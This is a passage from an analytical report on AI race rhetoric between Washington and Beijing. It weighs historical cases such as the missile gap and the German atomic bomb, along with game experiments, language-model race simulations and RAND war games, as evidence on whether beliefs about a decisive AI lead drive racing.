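Merton tested the belief by looking at what happened when people stopped acting on it. White trade unionists in America had excluded Black workers because they believed them to be natural strikebreakers. Shut out of most other jobs, many of these workers did break strikes. When unions in some industries admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared there. The same test for AI would require one government to change how it talks and acts, and then watch whether its rival slows down.

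Without that, the record can still favour one version over another.

| Version | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Talk makes the rival race | Private documents cite the speeches, and the rival then starts programmes aimed at AGI | The programmes began before the talk, or never began |
| Talk makes the loser's fate worse | Plans for using a lead shift from selling and sharing to coercion | The plans were the same before the talk |
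| Talk makes restraint look like defeat | Leaders reject limits they once supported, even when the rival offers to accept them too and allow inspections | Leaders oppose the same limits when nobody mentions a rival, or accept them despite the talk |

When two countries are racing as fast as they can, an observer can't tell whether they are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games each side races if it expects the other to. The difference shows when a government is fairly sure that its rival is holding back. In a trust dilemma, it should hold back as well, so better inspections ought to slow both sides down. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would take the chance to get ahead, and inspections would help only if they came with penalties for cheating.

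Comparing technologies could also help. If American talk is driving Chinese spending, that spending should rise faster in AI than in equally strategic fields that American politicians rarely mention. Even a faster rise would be hard to interpret, because American governments have usually paired their words about AI with restrictions on chips, and a Chinese official who asks for a bigger budget could be responding to either.

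## Historical cases of beliefs about a decisive technology

Several times in the twentieth century, leaders thought a technology was about to decide a great rivalry and acted on that belief. They were often wrong about what their rival had, although America's nuclear monopoly after 1945 was real. Historians can check some of these beliefs against the facts because governments have since opened many of their files, but it is too early to do the same for what Washington and Beijing believe about AI.

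### Germany in 1914

Before the First World War, most European armies believed that attacking was easier than defending. Under its 1913 regulations, the French army recognised no law but the offensive, and Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks before turning on Russia. In articles published together in 1984, the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder called this the "cult of the offensive". But machine guns and barbed wire mostly helped defenders, as did railways, which brought up reserves quickly. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone.

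Van Evera argued that the belief that attack is easy made war more likely, because a state that holds it has more to gain by striking first and more to fear from a growing neighbour. Snyder found that officers held this belief because offensive plans served armies' interests as organisations, justifying bigger budgets and leaving civilians less room to interfere.

German leaders also feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight. A Russian programme due to finish in 1917 would enlarge the peacetime army by about 40 percent, and French loans were paying for railways to carry it to the border faster. This threatened Germany's war plan, which depended on Russia being slow. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still hold its own. In July the chancellor,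 Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his aide Kurt Riezler that the future belonged to Russia.

The Russian programme existed, so the belief was not simply a delusion. No one can know whether Russia would have used its new strength against Germany. Its army collapsed in 1917, but only after almost three years of war.

The documents are also weaker evidence than they appear. Jagow wrote down Moltke's words after the war, and Riezler's entries for July 1914 are on loose sheets, unlike much of his diary, so some historians suspect that he rewrote them. Keir Lieber, a political scientist, argued in 2007 that newer research on the German army undermines the idea of a "cult of the offensive". Moltke had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be long and exhausting, and Lieber argued that Germany's leaders chose war knowing this. Snyder disagreed. Christopher Clark's 2012 book *The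 Sleepwalkers* spreads responsibility across all the great powers, which makes any explanation based on German beliefs less complete. The case is better evidence that fear of a future shift in power can lead to war than that a mistaken belief about technology caused this one.

### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin eight months earlier, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it now controlled.

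According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), Hitler decided against a sprint for the atomic bomb in June 1942, when his armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The American army set up the Manhattan Project that August. By 1944 the project used 0.4 percent of America's gross domestic product.

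The Allies discovered their mistake in November 1944, when an intelligence team called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project the next month because its purpose had gone, but he was the only scientist there to resign for that reason. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. British intelligence also secretly recorded ten captured German physicists, and the transcripts, released in 1992, show that the news of Hiroshima astonished them.

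A false belief about Germany started the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after that belief was corrected. By the time Alsos reached Strasbourg, officials had other reasons to continue. Japan was still fighting, and they had spent most of $2 billion without telling Congress what the money was for. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that within weeks of taking charge he had regarded the Soviet Union as the real enemy.

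The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union could not have built its own so quickly without American secrets to steal. It also accepts that the scientists were right to press for a bomb given what they knew. The claim about delay is harder to judge, since the US government might have wanted the bomb to use against Japan anyway.

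### A monopoly that did not bring world rule

America was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (dates from Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*). Of all technological leads, this one should have been the most likely to let one country dictate to the rest.

Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe. The Soviet Union objected to an American plan to put the world's atomic resources under an international authority. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin.

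One reason is that America had very few bombs. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* puts the stockpile at 9 at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that planners thought they needed about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, and that the armed forces did not have enough trained teams to assemble even the few bombs they had. Someone present when President Harry Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947 later recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

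The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe while the bombs were falling, so America's allies would have suffered in the war. And Truman did not want to rule the world by force. Some Americans called for a preventive attack while the monopoly lasted, but he rejected the idea.

The atomic monopoly still gave the United States some advantage, though far less than world rule. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin blockade. They could not carry atomic bombs, but Soviet leaders had to consider the possibility that they could. There is evidence that Soviet leaders feared the monopoly, which may help explain why they did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin.

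American officials overestimated how long their lead in nuclear weapons would last. In 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that same year. An American aircraft detected the fallout five days after the test. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and by that summer the American stockpile had reached 299 nuclear weapons.

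This case is evidence against the claim that a lead in a powerful technology is enough to bring dominance. It is weaker evidence about a country that could use its lead at once. Bombs needed plutonium, which reactors made slowly, whereas a company can copy an AI model in hours if it has the chips to run it. We also cannot know what a more ruthless president would have done with 400 bombs.

### The missile gap

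On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to America, and many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election.

American intelligence estimates of Soviet long-range missile forces fell steeply over four years. The figures in the table come from a CIA history of the "Missile Gap" (1970), originally written in 1968, and from the declassified September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

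| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 launchers |

Even the September figure was a little high. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, later wrote that the estimate was "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. The published text gives 10 to 25, which is also fewer than America had. Ellsberg may have been remembering a count of missiles at one confirmed site.

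The estimators had good information about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor, but almost none about how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but the Pentagon needed some for its plans. So they worked out what Soviet factories could produce and what Soviet strategy seemed to require, and assumed a smooth build-up. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, also in the Office of the Historian's collection, says its judgement rested partly on calculations of what Moscow would need. Finding no missile bases did not reassure the analysts, because they could not see most of the country. In reality, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome early missiles and wait for a better model.

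Some officials were closer to the truth. In April 1960 a working group led by an Army officer concluded that the test range was the only operational Soviet ICBM site, and its chairman briefed the director of the CIA. But the official projection for 1961 stayed largely unchanged until after the election. The Army often argued for lower estimates, while the Air Force, which would operate most of America's own ICBMs, often argued for higher ones.

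Photographs settled the argument over the missile gap. America's first successful spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and that mission alone brought back more pictures of the Soviet Union than 24 U-2 flights had, according to The Space Review's *LBJ's Space Race*. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had identified five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected, and had ruled out many suspected sites. Censors have removed the descriptions of sources from the published version of the analysts' estimate, but the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with the correction.

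Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had reached the same conclusion within weeks of taking office. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls telling reporters that there was a gap, "but it's in our favor". Republicans, perhaps jokingly, asked for a rerun of the election.

America went ahead with its nuclear build-up regardless. In a 1963 report to NATO, reproduced by History in Pieces (1963), McNamara boasted that the number of warheads on alert had more than doubled in two years. By the time of his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), America had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines. He said there that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case", but conceded that America would not have needed so large an arsenal had it known more about Soviet plans. He still thought the decisions of 1961 were justified.

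Lack of information cannot be the whole explanation, because Kennedy's administration settled the size of the Minuteman force after it knew that the missile gap was imaginary. In his 1980 book *Politics and Force Levels*, Desmond Ball traced the number largely to bargaining with Congress and with an Air Force that wanted many more missiles. Some of the new missiles also made America safer without adding to the threat, because those on submarines and in hardened silos were hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

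The Soviet Union then built up too. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian projected 250 to 350 Soviet launchers by mid-1965. The analysts of 1961 already believed that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as it had a suitable missile, so the Soviet buildup was not clearly a self-fulfilling prophecy. American building may have increased the eventual number of launchers or sped up their deployment, but the estimates alone cannot show by how much.

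### Lyndon Johnson and the control of space

Sputnik also inspired the closest historical parallel to "whoever wins AI wins". According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his party colleagues on 7 January 1958 that the winners of the race for space would be "masters of infinity" with "total control over the earth". "Control of space means control of the world," he said. He said that whoever held space could cause droughts and floods, raise the sea level and divert the Gulf Stream.

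Air Force generals made similar claims. One predicted that within ten years the Moon would be a rocket base for one side or the other. General Thomas White, the head of the Air Force, wrote in *Space Control and National Security* (White, 1958) that America must win the ability to control space so that free nations would stay pre-eminent.

Nobody has ever controlled the weather from orbit. The United States was also hardly behind the Soviet Union when Sputnik launched. Four days after the launch, a Pentagon official told President Dwight Eisenhower that the army's Redstone rocket could have put up a satellite at least a year earlier. The administration had chosen a slower civilian project because it did not think it was in a race. The Soviet rocket was so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not yet build small instruments and warheads.

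Johnson had political reasons to exaggerate. In NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), his aide George Reedy recalls a Democratic staffer arguing that space could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Reedy wrote Johnson a memorandum the next day. In a passage quoted by The Space Review, he said this might be a moment when good politics and statesmanship were as close "as a hand in a glove".

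Other participants told NASA that the effort was not partisan. Johnson's colleagues gave him the Senate inquiry partly because they thought another Democrat, Stuart Symington, would be too partisan. These recollections came 35 years later, mostly from people who had worked for or with Johnson, whereas Reedy wrote his memorandum in October 1957. The memorandum suggests that Johnson's staff saw both an opportunity and a real danger, but it doesn't show which mattered more to Johnson.

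Johnson's language soon changed. NASA's *60 years ago* says that his hearings, which took evidence from 73 experts, turned his view of space from a battlefield into a place of scientific and commercial potential. His speech about masters of infinity came right at the end of those hearings, so his view must have changed more slowly than this account suggests. But by November 1958 he was urging the United Nations to cooperate in space.

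Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He still agreed to spend more on defence than he thought necessary, and in July 1958 he signed the law that created NASA. Most historians now think he judged the danger well but did not explain his position clearly. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that the public panic is largely a myth and that most of the alarm came from politicians and journalists.

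Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, but this gave them no power over the Earth. Two years earlier, under President Johnson, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Outer Space Treaty, which prevents any country from claiming the Moon and bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The Space Review argues that Johnson wanted the treaty because he needed money for the Vietnam War. Whatever his motive, the two rivals agreed to give up what Johnson had described as the prize of their ten-year space race.

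Space still turned out to be very useful. The first major use of satellites was to show that the missile gap did not exist, and they now guide weapons, carry messages and detect missile launches.

### Who gained and what changed

In each case someone benefited from the belief, and correcting it usually changed less than one might expect.

| Case | Who gained from the belief | What corrected it | What happened next |
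|---|---|---|---|
| Attack is easy, 1914 | Generals seeking money and independence | The battles of 1914 | Armies dug trenches but went on attacking |
| A German bomb | Nobody much at first; later, those running the project | Captured papers | The project continued |
| A long nuclear monopoly | Officials who wanted to save money on defence | Fallout from the Soviet test | America built many more bombs |
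| The missile gap | Democrats, the Air Force, missile makers and Nikita Khrushchev | Satellite photographs | The build-up continued |
| Control of space | Johnson, the Air Force and scientists seeking grants | No single discovery | A treaty, and smaller budgets |

Rendall and colleagues compare today's lobbying about AI with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force in 1960 fits this description, although McNamara believed it made its estimate in good faith. A service that expects to fight with missiles will naturally worry about the enemy's missiles. The Soviet leader Khrushchev also encouraged the error by boasting about his rockets. The boasts brought him prestige, but they also helped American advocates of a build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind.

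Secret evidence can correct a leader's belief while leaving everyone else's unchanged. U-2 photographs had given Eisenhower some grounds for confidence before 1960, but he could not show them to voters without revealing the flights, so his critics saw him as complacent and unable to answer them. A government that learns by spying that a rival is not racing may likewise be unable to share the evidence without revealing how it was obtained.

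### The judgements nobody remembers

These cases overstate how often leaders get technology wrong. Historians and political scientists study the missile gap because it was such a large error, and the CIA has released 189 previously classified documents about it. Correct estimates leave fewer records and rarely have a name. In 1935, for example, British officials decided that radar could transform air defence. They were right, and radar helped win the Battle of Britain five years later, but scholars rarely cite their decision as a lesson about perceptions.

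Suppose governments have made 100 important judgements about new weapons, of which 80 were right and 20 were wrong. If historians write about 15 of the errors and only 10 of the successes, 60 percent of the published cases will be errors, three times the true rate. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To find them, researchers would have to list every technology that officials once thought might be decisive and check whether each estimate was right.

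The famous errors are also mostly overestimates. But governments that underrate a weapon may lose wars because of it, so doubting an alarming claim is not always the safe course. The cases can show how a false belief arises and survives, but not how likely today's beliefs about AI are to be false.

### Counting missiles and judging AI

In a paper for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues suggest that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to AI. The parallel holds in at least one respect. In 1957 American analysts estimated what the Soviet Union could build and treated that as what it would build. Someone who concludes that China is racing for AGI because it has the engineers, money and motive to do so makes the same leap. Failing to find a secret programme doesn't settle the matter either, if the programme would be hard to detect.

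As CNAS (2021) argued, AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile or a tank. An ICBM poses one kind of threat, and a country either has it or doesn't. AI could make a country richer, better at hacking and better at medicine, all to different degrees, so there may be no single gap between countries to discover or disprove.

The most important difference is that analysts could count missiles. Even partial evidence put rough limits on the total. If complexes are spread evenly and photographs of half the likely areas show five, there are probably about ten in all and certainly not hundreds. The count also stays roughly correct for a while, because a complex takes many months to build.

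Overhead photography exposed Khrushchev's bluff, but nothing comparable can show what an AI system can do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology needs distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Checking that a country has no dangerous military AI would require access to its economic and military secrets. AI is also easier to fake. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could pretend to have made an advance and lead its rivals to pursue something unachievable at great expense.

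Some of the evidence about AI is better than anything the analysts of 1960 had. American officials can test a Chinese model on the day of its release, whereas those analysts could not test Soviet missiles. Researchers can use satellite images to find large data centres and to help estimate how many chips are inside, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. Such estimates could disprove a claim that China had secretly built ten times as much computing power as America. They would not show what an unreleased model could do, or whether a better training method had suddenly made the same chips several times more useful.

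## Experiments, war games and exercises

Researchers can invent a race, run it many times and change one thing at a time, or they can give officials a made-up crisis. They can't rerun history to see, for example, what the United States would have built if its leaders had known in 1958 that there was no missile gap. Formal models offer the same kind of control as experiments and games, but they have to assume how people decide.

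### A race for 100 points

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and put them in pairs. Of the 471, 340 finished. Each person played a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

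Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything the player had earned. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

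Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often. The researchers had also measured people's general appetite for risk beforehand with a choice of gambles, and it didn't predict how they raced.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was that players imitated their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time.

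The effect in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to move a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing it to 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left players' first moves out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. Reckless players tend to get ahead, which may hide any tendency for a lead to make players more cautious. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers assigned the level of risk at random but the players' own choices determined who fell behind.

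It is less odd than it looks that people treated 60 and 90 percent alike. The rules of the game imply these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

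At 10 percent, choosing Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At both 60 and 90 percent, the players are in a trust dilemma, so a player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe does better by choosing it too.

Players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which lets them cheat at little risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round wins all 100 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one Unsafe round carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the player who cheats can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

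The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing their early results. It differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small gap. Their regressions point to more Unsafe play at 10 percent, as one would expect, although a caption gives the opposite direction.

Two of the rules may make this race harsher than a real one. A lead of half a step wins the entire prize, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the claim that arriving slightly earlier is enough. A player who comes second keeps only the points earned along the way. The game is too mild in another respect, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. If a company or country lost control of a superintelligence, its careful rival would suffer too.

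### Language models in the same race

A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), compared 340 of the human players with seven language models playing the game. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and several were small and cheap. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

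GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average, but a model can come close to that average without playing like a person. When the researchers sorted sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, people used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano played 95 percent of its races in three mostly safe ones. The rival's last move best predicted a person's next move. GPT-5-nano responded more to its position in the race, and two of the Gemini models to the level of risk.

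Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model may therefore produce moves that look strategic even if it can't work out their effects.

In races with three to five players, the researchers told some models what kind of executive was running the company. Without a description, GPT-5-nano behaved as the "falling behind" theory predicts, choosing Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When a sentence described the executive as having a strong taste for risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading.

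Other descriptions had the executive believe either that rival firms do better through mutual restraint or that they can gain only at each other's expense. This comes close to testing how the race narrative affects a player. But officials who hear a president's speech have their own opinions, rivals and careers to consider, so they may not respond like a model following its instructions. Experiments on models are more useful for finding flaws in a game before researchers pay people to play it.

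### How to test a belief about the prize

Neither study tests whether beliefs about the prize matter, because every player knew that the winner would get 100 points. The researchers varied the danger of racing but not the prize.

To see what is missing, suppose that in some races the winner gets 60 points and the loser 40. The total stays at 100, but the prize, *W* − *L*, falls from 100 to 20. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player facing a rival who always chooses Unsafe would earn about 27 points by racing under either rule. Playing Safe would earn only 5 points if the winner takes all, but 45 if the loser gets 40. The player should therefore race under the winner-take-all rule but play Safe under the new one. Cheating with a single Unsafe round in a nine-round race would also gain only about 7 points, instead of 44.

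That version changes the actual prize. To change only the players' beliefs about it, a computer could choose one of the two rules by a coin toss and keep the choice secret until the end. Each player would get a private report of the rule and be told that such reports are right 80 percent of the time. Experimental economists try not to lie to participants, and telling players that the report may be wrong avoids doing so. Among pairs whose real rule is 60 and 40, about a fifth of the players would then have good reason to think that the winner takes all.

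Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who reads "winner takes all" in their report should expect 13 points from Safe and 27 from Unsafe. A player who reads "60 and 40" should expect 37 from Safe and 27 from Unsafe. If beliefs drive behaviour, the first player will race and the second won't, even though the true prize is the same. If both race equally often, the size of the perceived prize matters less than the formal models imply, at least for people like the participants.

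Further experiments could show some players which report their rival received, to separate a player's own view of the prize from their beliefs about the rival's view. Researchers could also let one player send the other a free message before the start, such as "whoever wins this wins everything", and see whether the recipient races more. A third design could let players pay to push a rival back a step, as a rough equivalent of sabotage. These experiments would need more participants than the 2026 experiment, which had about 100 to 140 in each group and could only just detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

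### Messages about an arms race

Survey experiments can test how voters react to rhetoric about AI rivalry, which matters if leaders avoid restraint for fear of looking weak. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included one in a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They randomly gave respondents a nationalist message about AI, a warning about the dangers of an arms race with China, an appeal to common humanity, or no message. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

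On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and investment. Those who had read the warning agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment. This gives some support to the hope that talking about the dangers of a race can help prevent one, and suggests that voters did not see restraint as defeat.

But the survey took place more than four years before most Americans had used a chatbot, and respondents read one short message, whereas American voters have since heard years of speeches about winning the AI race. The messages also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much the size of the prize matters to voters. Testing that would require messages that differ only in what the winner gains, such as world dominance or higher software sales.

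### RAND's workshops in 2017

RAND began asking experts about perceptions of AI before the race narrative became widespread. In May and June 2017, a few months before Putin's lesson for schoolchildren, it held three workshops on AI and nuclear weapons, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. Geist and Lohn (2018) drew on the workshops in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* and concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends "as much or more" on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do.

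Geist and Lohn's main example was a system that uses AI to find and target all of an enemy's nuclear launchers. Such a system might never work, because the data are poor and the enemy can interfere with them. But a government that fears it might work could spread out its weapons, shorten the time it needs to launch them or build new ones. Russia had already revealed its plans for the Poseidon torpedo in a television leak that looked accidental but that most Western observers thought was deliberate. Geist and Lohn saw the torpedo as a response to American missile defences and to America's ability to target Russian weapons. They also warned that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does. One plausible reason is that the enemy still has time to act before the system is finished.

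At the second workshop, experts disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's launchers. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group, which included a leading expert on AI systems that learn to produce convincing fakes, thought the enemy could always fool it. Governments employ people from both camps, so what they believe in a crisis could depend on whom they happen to ask.

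The paper supports its conclusion about perceptions with an argument rather than with measurements from the workshops. The argument is good, but it concerns one military capability, and a government could fear for its submarines without believing that the winner of an AI race takes everything. The paper sets superintelligence aside as having limited relevance to nuclear war, on the grounds that superintelligence would either save or destroy humanity. People who now worry about a decisive lead would say that this leaves out the most important case.

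### Runners-up who attack

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams run governments and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful. In a 2024 report on 43 games held over four years, facilitators described races between teams as destabilising. They saw runners-up come to feel justified in attacking a rival that was about to win. Players also made international agreements, but these were often hard to sustain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

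The inequality *q* × *L* > *K* predicts these attacks by runners-up if players think that losing means being dominated. The attacks fit less well with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state would be more willing to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. However, the game may not be a fair test of that judgement. If play stops soon after one team builds the most powerful AI, the winner has little time to defend a monopoly, and the losers know they have only a few turns left to act. The losers also don't have to live with the consequences of their attack.

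The larger problem is that the designers of such games decide how powerful AI becomes and what it does for its owner. If the facilitators tell players that transformative AI is coming and that whoever has it can dictate to the others, an attack shows that the players understood the briefing, but it is weak evidence about whether real leaders would accept the same premise. Facilitators also decide whether an attack succeeds, and a team that has just seen a cyberattack work with few resources will try another.

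A list of patterns that facilitators remember is weaker evidence than a count, because dramatic endings are easier to recall than games in which the teams signed a dull agreement and kept it. It would help to know how many of the 43 games included an attack by a runner-up, and what that team's players had said beforehand about the consequences of losing.

### Two hours as the National Security Council

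RAND's Day After AGI exercises come closer to showing what people believe. RAND models each one on a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the participants discuss a crisis and recommend a response. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reported in October 2025 that it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in two-hour sessions. He put participation at more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds.

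*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. Participants first learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reports crossing a threshold that it says represents AGI, and asks the government for help.

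Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, some of which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Their views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Because all participants had the same facts, this is the most direct evidence from any of these exercises that beliefs about what winning would bring affect what people recommend.

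The relationship is still a correlation, because RAND didn't assign the beliefs. Participants who saw a large first-mover advantage may already have distrusted China or favoured bold action. Hawks have a reason to find claims about a decisive lead convincing, because the claims support what they already want to do. Predd and colleagues also describe what groups of participants tended to say, which makes it hard to judge how strong the relationship was.

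The participants did not know whether AGI gives a lasting advantage, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. They also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were believable. But they often favoured more investment, looser energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A report that China was racing was often enough to make them want to speed up before they had settled what the winner would get.

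The exercise can't show what would happen next, because all the players are on the American side and China's programme is scripted. In a real rivalry, Chinese officials would see America speed up and respond. They might also have announced a 12-month goal mainly to impress their superiors. A better test of whether fear of a race can start one would include a Chinese team that could choose whether to race and an American team with imperfect intelligence about that choice.

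### Who plays, and how to learn more from them

None of these players is a head of state. Participants in the 2026 experiment, almost half of them South African and about a tenth Polish, stood to lose part of a small payment. RAND's participants are closer to the people who would advise a president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants in another scenario, on a virus made with the help of AI, included senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

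The difference between leaders and ordinary people may matter less than it seems. In a 2022 article, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars tend to exaggerate the gap between the two. But these experiments mostly asked elites what they would do. A president deciding whether to bomb data centres will have had months of briefings and will fear nuclear retaliation, and no sample of participants can reproduce those conditions.

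A War on the Rocks article about a war game on deterring cyberattacks defends such exercises because the alternative is, to some extent, "no data at all". This argument is reasonable for a preventive attack over AGI, which has never happened. Games can reveal options that planners had overlooked and arguments that officials find persuasive. They are much less reliable for estimating how often leaders would attack, because the attack rate in a game depends on assumptions the designers wrote into the scenario.

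RAND could learn more from the exercises it already runs by varying the briefing. Half the groups could read an intelligence assessment saying that AGI would give its first owner a lasting military advantage, and the other half could read one saying that rivals would catch up within a year. Everything else would stay the same. Observers who didn't know which version a group had read would then score how aggressive its recommendations were.

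Six sessions would be too few. Even the clearest possible result, with all three groups given the alarming assessment more aggressive than all three given the reassuring one, would occur by chance one time in 20. With 52 sessions, a moderate difference would be detectable, and the result would no longer depend on whether hawks believe in decisive leads.

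## What Washington and Beijing did as the talk spread

Government policies are better evidence of belief than choices in an experiment, because players risk only a few dollars, while governments that act on a belief about AI can lose export earnings, good relations and elections. If American officials thought the winner would take all, they should have acted as if losing were unacceptable. If their talk then pushed China into a race, Beijing's policies should have moved towards AGI after the talk began. The American government has acted that way only some of the time, and most changes in Chinese policy have better explanations than American speeches.

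### Chip controls and military budgets

On 7 October 2022 Joe Biden's administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Jake Sullivan had called for "as large of a lead as possible" three weeks earlier, so in this case the policy matched the words. In announcing the controls, the Commerce Department said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, added that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal Beijing had set in 2017, but none of these reasons concerned AGI.

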